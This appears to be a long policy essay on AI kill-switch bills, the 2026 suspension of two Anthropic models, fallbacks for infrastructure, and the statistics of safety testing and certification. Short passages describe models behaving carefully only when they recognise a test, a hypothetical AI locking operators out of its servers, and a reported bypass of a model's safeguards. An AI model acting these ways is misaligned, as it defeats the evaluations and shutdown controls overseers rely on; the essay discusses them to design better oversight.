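A separate bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

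Paul had a point about the breadth of the mandate, but his example shows why shutting a system down is often easier than working without it. A hospital can already turn off its prescription software, but it needs a pharmacist with time to check for dangerous drug combinations while the software is off.

Paul also objected to regulating a whole industry without hearings, as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

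### The withdrawal of June 2026

The federal government had already caused a sudden shutdown without a kill-switch law. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find security holes in software and show how to exploit them.

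The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. H.R. 9917 would require the ability to suspend particular accounts, but that would not have prevented the full suspension unless Anthropic also knew each user's nationality.

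The sudden suspension frustrated Anthropic's cybersecurity and technology customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A team using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in a water company's software would have had to stop or find another tool, while attackers kept using theirs.

Two weeks after the order, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and there were reportedly more than 100, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Giving them access first was sensible, but a control room that depended on the model could not have waited two weeks.

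The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought Fable 5 through the large cloud companies got it back slightly later. The restored version would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm. A customer who had tested Fable 5 on those tasks before June would have needed to test it again.

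This shutdown was a fairly mild test of how losing a model affects users. Both models were new, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older ones, so customers could switch to those. A similar order could do far more damage once utilities and hospitals have spent two years building their work around a model.

### The dispute over the switch

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the required shutdown mechanism a backdoor that attackers would try to use. The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year.

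The comparison is weak for models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer can already turn those off, as Anthropic did in June, so the bill would add little that an attacker could use. The article also concedes that the Clipper chip threatened the privacy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens a service's availability.

But losing a widely used service can cause serious harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Someone who stole the credentials for a popular model's off-switch could cause a similar outage deliberately. CISA could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by giving each region or group of customers a separate switch.

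CyberScoop's article also predicts that foreign governments will distrust American AI agents that can be shut off remotely. The June order had already given them reason to, and a law with defined triggers and a right of appeal might worry them less than an improvised use of export controls.

The sponsors published their case before these criticisms appeared, but parts of it serve as a reply. Lieu's office argues that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June because no proper procedure existed. It also quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". His point is that customers in high-stakes markets will buy more AI if they know someone can stop it. That is plausible for a hospital that controls the shutdown, but a hospital whose supplier or government can stop the system without warning has a reason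 to buy less.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when they could justify it. H.R. 9917 does settle the first question by giving the decision to the Trump administration, as The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes. The objection about when a shutdown would be justified is stronger, because an administration that wanted to punish a company could describe a minor act of disobedience as a loss of control, and the company would stay shut down while it appealed.

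Some critics also doubt that a switch would work when people most needed it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI that attacks air traffic control and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock people out. A switch that depends on those passwords would be useless, but a technician could still cut the power. The switch should therefore be somewhere the AI cannot reach, and it should be tested. H.R. 9917 does not explicitly require either. It directs CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, but these are due three months after the binding rules.

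Even a kill switch that works perfectly may go unused if stopping the AI costs too much. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a misbehaving model will cause a $5 billion accident this week, so waiting has an expected cost of $100 million. If customers have no fallback and a week without the model would cost them $300 million, waiting looks cheaper. If fallbacks cut that cost to $30 million, the officials should stop the model now. A kill switch's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the organisations that use AI have fallbacks, but H.R. 9917 places no duties on those organisations.

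### What operators could have to do

Federal guidance already describes what some of those duties might be. In April 2026 NIST proposed a critical infrastructure supplement to its voluntary AI framework. The proposal, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing abilities in stages instead of all at once) among the sector's "stringent requirements". Its examples include robots with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which always respond to the same input in the same way, and optimisation systems that alert human supervisors as their performance degrades. The document is only a concept note, so it sets no tests or time limits.

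In December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to design AI so that it can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to include AI failure in their emergency plans. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding on private utilities.

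A regulator that wanted a binding version could copy an existing rule for the power grid. NERC requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to plan for losing a control centre. They must be able to get backup functions fully working within two hours, and must test this every year by running on the backup for at least two hours. The regulator could require the same for the loss of an AI, with a time limit for each task that lets operators notice the failure, decide what to do and switch over before harm occurs. For the voltage controller, harm might begin within ten minutes at the busiest hour of the day, so the utility should rehearse the switchover at that hour.

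A two-hour test would not show whether staff could manage without the agent for 19 days, as long as the June withdrawal lasted. Suppose a control room with an agent handles 120 switching orders per eight-hour shift. Without the agent, its two operators can each write and check three orders an hour, or 48 in total per shift. If 40 of the 120 are urgent, the operators can do those and eight more, leaving 72 undone. At three shifts a day, the backlog after 19 days would be about 4,100 orders, many of them for maintenance that keeps equipment from failing. The utility would need extra trained staff on call, or a list of work that can safely wait three weeks.

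Manual operation also requires equipment that people can work by hand. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility that replaces its manual controls to save money would lose that option, so a rule could require utilities to keep those controls and have staff use them regularly.

Graceful degradation would let the utility keep the agent's safer functions when something goes wrong. The limits in this example are illustrative.

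| What the agent may do | When it loses that permission |
| --- | --- |
| Send switching orders within its operating envelope | Its grid data are more than 30 seconds old |
| Draft orders for an operator to approve | Operators reject two drafts in an hour |
| Summarise alarms | A summary leaves out a serious alarm |

A separate program with fixed rules would withdraw each permission and alert the operators, because a faulty agent might misjudge its own condition. Restoring a permission should require a person's approval. Otherwise, an agent with an unreliable data connection could gain and lose control of the breakers several times an hour, leaving the operators unsure whether they or the agent had control.

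The fallback also has to be independent of whatever failed. An earlier version of the same model, which H.R. 9917 suggests as one option, would help if the latest update caused the problem, but not if both versions had the same flaw or the developer's servers were down. For the voltage controller, an ordinary regulator at the substation avoids both problems. No simple device can write switching orders, so the control room's fallback has to be people, and the utility has to keep paying for their practice even in years when the agent works well.

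## Numerical safety targets and what testing can prove

The more often an AI fails, the better its fallback has to be. In aviation, industrial control and nuclear power, officials and engineers have set numerical limits on how often a system may fail. Congress or an agency could easily set one for AI, but showing that a system meets it is much harder, because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any practical test.

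### "Safe enough" as a number

Aviation has the best-known target, about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but the regulation itself contains no number. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, reproduced by CustomsMobile, each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. European guidance defines the phrase in figures and in words. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, it means that nobody expects the failure during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, is voluntary, and a manufacturer can propose another way to show compliance.

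The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how aviation arrived at its limit of one failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. To improve on that, the target for all systems together became less than one per 10 million hours. Engineers then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them. An AI regulator could copy this method only with a similar accident record and some idea of how many ways the system can fail, and nobody has either for a control-room agent.

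Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They also point out that the target excludes software faults. The standard's writers had found no trustworthy way to estimate how often software errors would occur, so they asked manufacturers to follow good development practices instead. The FAA still relies on this approach, called development assurance. It works poorly for neural networks because nobody wrote the rules a network follows and reviewers can't check them line by line.

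IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose a level according to how much the equipment must reduce risk.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for equipment in constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for equipment that rarely acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
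| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A voltage controller belongs in the middle column because it runs continuously. A relay that disconnects customers only when the grid is collapsing belongs in the last column. A rule that used the wrong unit could allow a dangerous relay, since one that fails every time it is needed may still have almost no failures per hour.

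The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures risk to people instead of equipment failures. Under its 1986 policy statement, which the NRC still cites, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, and reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of prompt death from other accidents. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* converts the second goal to five deaths a year per 10 million people living within a mile of a plant. The policy statement is not a regulation, but it has influenced the NRC's regulatory decisions.

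### As safe as a human

People usually propose a relative target for driverless cars, that the AI should be at least as safe as a human driver. This is far more lenient than the nuclear goal. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had done all the driving that year and been exactly as safe as people, they would have killed just as many. The nuclear limit of five in 10 million, applied to the whole US population, would have allowed about 160 deaths.

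Some of that difference is reasonable. A reactor's neighbours didn't choose the risk, and they could get their electricity from another source. Rejecting a car that is as safe as a human driver saves nobody, because a human then makes the trip. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cites a RAND Corporation study that found deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo would benefit from that policy, but the reasoning is sound if the cars are safer than human drivers at the start.

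A human benchmark is also hard to define. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. The average also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Police count car crashes, but many jobs have no usable record of human error. For example, nobody publishes how often grid operators open the wrong breaker.

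### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system has a fixed chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

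*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a head-scan tool examines 3,000 scans that show bleeding and misses none, its miss rate is probably below one in 1,000. More exactly, a tool that missed one bleed in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of catching all 3,000. If the tool misses one, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two misses raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

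| Target | Clean record needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head-scan tool misses fewer than 1 bleed in 1,000 | 3,000 scans with bleeds | Hours, if the scans are on file |
| Voltage controller has less than 1 dangerous failure per million hours | 3 million hours | About four months with 1,000 controllers |
| Driverless cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
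| Aircraft system has less than 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |

Kalra and Paddock calculated the driving figures. Their 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths, and a test of that length would reject many good cars. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, with only a 5% chance of none. A car twice as safe would fail 78% of the time, and one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

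A test that allows for some deaths has to be much longer. Kalra and Paddock found that it would take about 11 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than people, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the safer cars. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

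### Why debugging and longer tests fall short

Fixing faults as testing reveals them makes software more reliable, but reaching a very low failure rate this way could take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, studied this approach in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs at the first recorded measurement to less than 0.1% by the sixth. Extending that trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

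Testing has diminishing returns because testers find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the program could then run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix from testing except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

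Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system will keep running without failure after it passes a test. If an engineer starts with no idea how reliable the system is, and it runs for *T* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An engineer who wants to claim a million hours after testing for 1,000 must have believed most of that claim before the test began.

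That prior belief can have good grounds, such as a simple design or long experience with similar equipment. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage, arguing that nobody would build a car without many precautions. But the contributor's own research group found strong claims hard to prove. With novel AI systems, there are also few similar systems to learn from.

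Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day could meet their very strict target in about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years. The head-scan tool is easier to test because it can process a year's scans overnight. Aircraft controls and grid controllers get new inputs constantly, and each action changes what happens next, so stored data can't fully replace running them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while acknowledging how difficult it is to demonstrate such high reliability that way.

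### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has one of the largest published safety records of any high-stakes AI system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
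| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury figures correspond to about 180 crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so any conclusion about safety depends on whether the comparison is fair.

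Waymo took its human benchmark from police crash reports and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so the company gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For both Waymo and human drivers, it counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

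Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The national estimate may not be right for these cities, but even if it were far off, Waymo's injury rate would still be much lower than the human rate.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo had no data to adjust for the time of day and no public figures for taxi drivers, who would be a closer match. Newer cars don't seem to explain the result. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent models with human drivers. The advantage varies by place and type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, and 96% fewer at intersections but 48%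 fewer in rear-end collisions.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its 68% reduction measures something different from Waymo's 82%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the data covered 2021 to 2024 and that Waymo did worse than people in Austin. Waymo had few driverless miles there by then, and its own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was more sceptical of the study because crash data are much harder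 to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than the average driver on ordinary streets in the same cities, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but the crash counts in a comparison that ignores fault. With one death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country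 roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

The low rate of serious injuries is still encouraging, because serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so its cars would have to fail in a very unusual pattern to kill more people than human drivers do. But a rare software fault could cause one terrible crash without causing many smaller ones first. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised concerns about catastrophic crashes and have pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

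### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the system, its surroundings and its chance of failure all stay the same. A safety claim therefore has to specify the conditions it covers, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so its 271 million miles provide very little evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

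Engineers call such a change distribution shift, meaning the system now receives inputs unlike those in its training or tests. It can happen without anyone moving the system. Suppose the head-scan tool passes its test on 3,000 bleeds, which supports a miss rate below 0.1%. The hospital then buys a new scanner that handles 10% of patients, and the tool misses 5% of bleeds on that scanner's images. The overall miss rate is now at least 0.5%, five times the limit. The hospital should repeat the test with images from the new scanner before using the tool on them.

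Large fleets can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand cars driving in one city for a day produce 1,000 car-days of data but cover only one day's weather. Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road across the city. Few human drivers would have done the same. Crash rates also leave out some harms, such as a stalled car delaying an ambulance.

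Attackers make the failure rate almost meaningless. A maintenance ticket that causes the control-room agent to open the wrong breaker may turn up by chance once in a billion tickets, but someone who discovers the wording can send it every day. Aviation's numerical targets don't cover this problem. Aircraft safety assessments include outside events such as lightning and bird strikes but exclude sabotage (Sassofia, 2023), and the industry has separate standards for security.

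Evidence from earlier software may also no longer apply after an update. Waymo combines results from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few miles to compare. Suppose its latest release has driven 20 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 75 injury crashes over that distance, so a large improvement would be obvious. They would have had only about four crashes with serious injuries and probably no deaths, so the miles alone could not show whether the release had made fatal crashes more likely. Waymo approves each release using other tests and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

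The problem is worse for an agent that changes every week. If 1,000 control rooms use it around the clock, they produce 168,000 hours of experience between updates. A week without failures supports a rate below one failure per 56,000 hours, which would still allow up to three failures a week across all 1,000 rooms. The operators could count hours from before an update only if they had good reason to think the update left the agent's dangerous behaviour unchanged.

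Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Ordinary software can do this too: from 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought it was being tested.

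Suppose an agent completes 10,000 simulated shifts without giving a dangerous order, but recognises 9,000 of them as simulations and is careful in those only because it recognises them. The other 1,000 shifts are the only evidence of how it behaves at work, so the limit is 3/1,000 instead of 3/10,000. If it recognises every simulation, the test supports no limit. Evaluators usually don't know how many tests a model has recognised, and the model may not mention it. This is less of a problem for the voltage controller, which receives only voltages and loads and so has few clues that it is being tested.

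A utility can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by giving it live alarms and recording its orders without carrying them out, though the agent might still notice that the breakers never move. The utility can give it fewer clues by planting a few test cases among real tasks, as employers could do to check human reviewers. If the agent does much better on obvious tests than on hidden ones, the utility should disregard the results of the obvious ones.

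### Ways around the limit

Engineers have long known that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. One response is redundancy. Identical copies can all fail at once, as Ariane 5's guidance units did, so some engineers have separate teams write each version. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes on a foggy evening is hard for any camera-based AI to see, whoever trained it.

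Testing may not reveal that redundant programs fail together more often than independence would predict. Suppose three programs vote on each action and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the rate is over 300 times as high, but a test lasting a century would have only about an 8% chance of observing such a failure. Redundancy is still worth having, particularly with different kinds of sensor, but a regulator shouldn't accept a failure rate calculated by multiplying the rates of the parts.

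A simple backup controller is a better answer for many physical systems. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can apply rigorous proofs and reliability calculations only to systems designed to make such analysis manageable. The utility can therefore keep a complicated AI and limit it with a simple device. Suppose the AI voltage controller chooses a dangerous setting at most once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails to block at most one in 10,000 of those settings. Together they let a dangerous setting through at most once in 10 million hours.

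The utility can test both parts in a reasonable time. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 failure-free hours from the AI, or about four months with one controller, and 30,000 failure-free tests of the backup, or three weeks at one a minute. Testing the pair as a single unit would take 30 million hours. Confidence in the combined claim is slightly below 95% because each result has its own uncertainty. The backup tests must also use settings like the dangerous ones the AI actually produces. If both devices read the same broken voltage sensor, the backup may fail at the same time as the AI.

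For a very simple backup, engineers can go further and prove mathematically that its program never lets through a setting outside a fixed range. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any real application was yet small enough for such a proof to give practically complete assurance. Since then, researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof covers a description of the system and not the system itself. That warning still applies, because if an engineer enters the wrong range, a proven backup will still enforce it.

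British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let a plant's designers assume that software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good the software looked. If the plant needed better protection, they had to add a separate safety mechanism. A federal regulator could similarly cap the reliability that vendors could claim for AI, and adjust the cap as evidence accumulated. This would stop a vendor from meeting a strict target with an optimistic calculation.

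Simulation can produce rare events much faster than road testing can. If a child runs out from behind a parked car once in 100,000 miles, 10,000 simulated versions provide as many of these events as a billion miles of driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulator contains only the dangers its designers thought of. Uber had not designed its software to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and a simulator built on the same assumption would not have included the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Regulators can partly check a simulator by having the company use it to predict the rate of minor crashes on real roads, then comparing the prediction with the actual rate.

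Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, followed by rules that change as evidence comes in. A company might begin with ten cars or control rooms and add more as the clean record grows. Starting small doesn't make the first failure much less likely. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that starts with 1,000 clean hours and no other evidence has only a 0.1% chance of reaching a million without failing, however many stages the company uses. Staging limits how many copies are running when a fault appears. If a storm triggers a fault in every copy of the agent at once, it affects ten control rooms instead of 1,000, and the developer can fix the fault before expanding. But the first failure must still be tolerable. A taxi company can start with a few cars at low speed, while a utility would have to start its agent with an operating envelope too small to black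 out a city.

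## Approval before deployment and the safety case

Whether a utility may switch a system on depends on more than a long clean record. The law must also specify who has to produce the evidence, who judges it, and what happens while it is in dispute. American regulation does this in several ways, and politicians tend to call all of them "certification".

A licence, which the government can suspend, permits an organisation to carry on an activity such as running a reactor. Product approval is narrower, because an agency examines one design before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its product meets published standards, and the government checks afterwards, if at all. In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines the company or its product and reports its findings. A safety case, the structured argument that Waymo uses for its releases, is a way of presenting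 evidence rather than a form of permission. An agency, an auditor or the company's own board could judge it.

| Arrangement | Who has to prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | The applicant must show that it can run the activity safely | The activity cannot start |
| Product approval | The maker must show that this design is safe enough | The product stays off the market |
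| Self-certification | The maker needs grounds for its declaration, but the government must prove a violation | Sales go ahead, and where no standard exists there is nothing to certify |
| Third-party audit | The company must satisfy the auditor | Sales usually go ahead, unless the law makes a good report a condition |
| Safety case | Whoever wants to use the system must argue that it is safe | It depends on whether anyone has to accept the argument first |

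Understaffed agencies can take months to act, so the last column may matter as much as the quality of the review. A slow agency costs the maker money under product approval, while under self-certification the public bears the risk until the agency reviews the product. The FDA's rule for testing higher-risk medical devices on patients is one compromise. The agency has 30 days after receiving an application to object, and if it doesn't, the company may begin.

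### How three agencies do it

The head-scan tool needs product approval. In 2018 the FDA reviewed the first software that alerted specialists to suspected strokes on scans, and put the category in its middle risk class. Later tools of this kind usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, and the maker cannot sell the tool until the FDA clears it.

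AI strains this process because its makers want to keep changing it. In December 2022 Congress allowed "predetermined change control plans", in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software each time, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without further approval. The agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan for the head-scan tool might cover new scanners. The maker would collect 3,000 scans with bleeds from each new scanner model and release the retrained tool only if it flagged every one. This approach works for software with one kind of input and one kind of output. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a plan for the control-room agent, because nobody can list in advance what a new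 underlying model will do differently.

The FDA can clear an AI device without seeing a trial on patients. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. A 6% recall rate is tolerable, but the timing suggests that testing before sale could have caught some of the faults.

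The FAA requires an aircraft maker to get one certificate for the design, another for the factory and a third for each aircraft. In July 2024, the agency published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI, which separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in flight. The roadmap starts with learned AI in low-risk uses, because engineers can test a fixed version and treat the next one as a design change. The FAA also tells engineers to avoid personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with people. The roadmap is a plan, not a rule, so a company that wants a neural network to control an airliner still has to negotiate with the FAA, case by case, over the evidence for its safety.

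Cars are at the other extreme, because manufacturers have certified their own vehicles to federal standards since 1966. NHTSA buys and tests some cars and can order recalls. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well software drives, so a company can put an AI driver into an ordinary car without NHTSA ever examining its driving decisions. The agency has more control over vehicles without steering wheels, because these may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers. It can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, and in 2025 it promised to decide on exemptions faster.

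Representative Latta's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise that cap to 90,000 and require makers to prepare a safety case for their automated driving systems. It would not require NHTSA's approval before sale. The safety case requirement would therefore change less than it seems to, since NHTSA would still have to find any flaws in the safety case. But companies would have to write down what they believe about their systems' safety and why, which would help investigators after a crash and might embarrass a few companies into fixing problems beforehand.

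### A safety case for a water plant

For example, a safety case might cover an AI that a town wants to use to set the chlorine dose at a plant that treats river water. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive. Federal rules prohibit the disinfectant level in water leaving such a plant from staying below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated well water killed seven people in May 2000 and made more than 2,000 ill. The public inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak.

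The main claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. It might read: "In river conditions like those of the past ten years, the AI will cause a breach of the four-hour limit less than once in 100 years." Four smaller claims support the main claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI seldom asks for too little chlorine | Six months of recommendations, with operators still running the pump | A flood or algal bloom unlike anything in those six months |
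| A separate controller overrides low doses and sounds an alarm when measured chlorine is low | Thousands of simulated bad doses | An engineer enters the wrong range |
| The chlorine reading is right | A daily sample that an operator tests by hand | A dirty analyser that reads too high |
| Operators can take over within an hour | Unannounced drills on every shift | One person on duty at night, busy elsewhere |

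The third claim is the weakest, because the AI and the controller both rely on the same reading. If the analyser reads too high, the AI cuts the dose and the controller does not detect the fault. The hand sample is taken once a day, so it has only a one in six chance of catching the fault within four hours. If the analyser fails this way once every two years, the plant would breach the limit about once every 2.4 years. However good the AI is, the case fails by a factor of 40.

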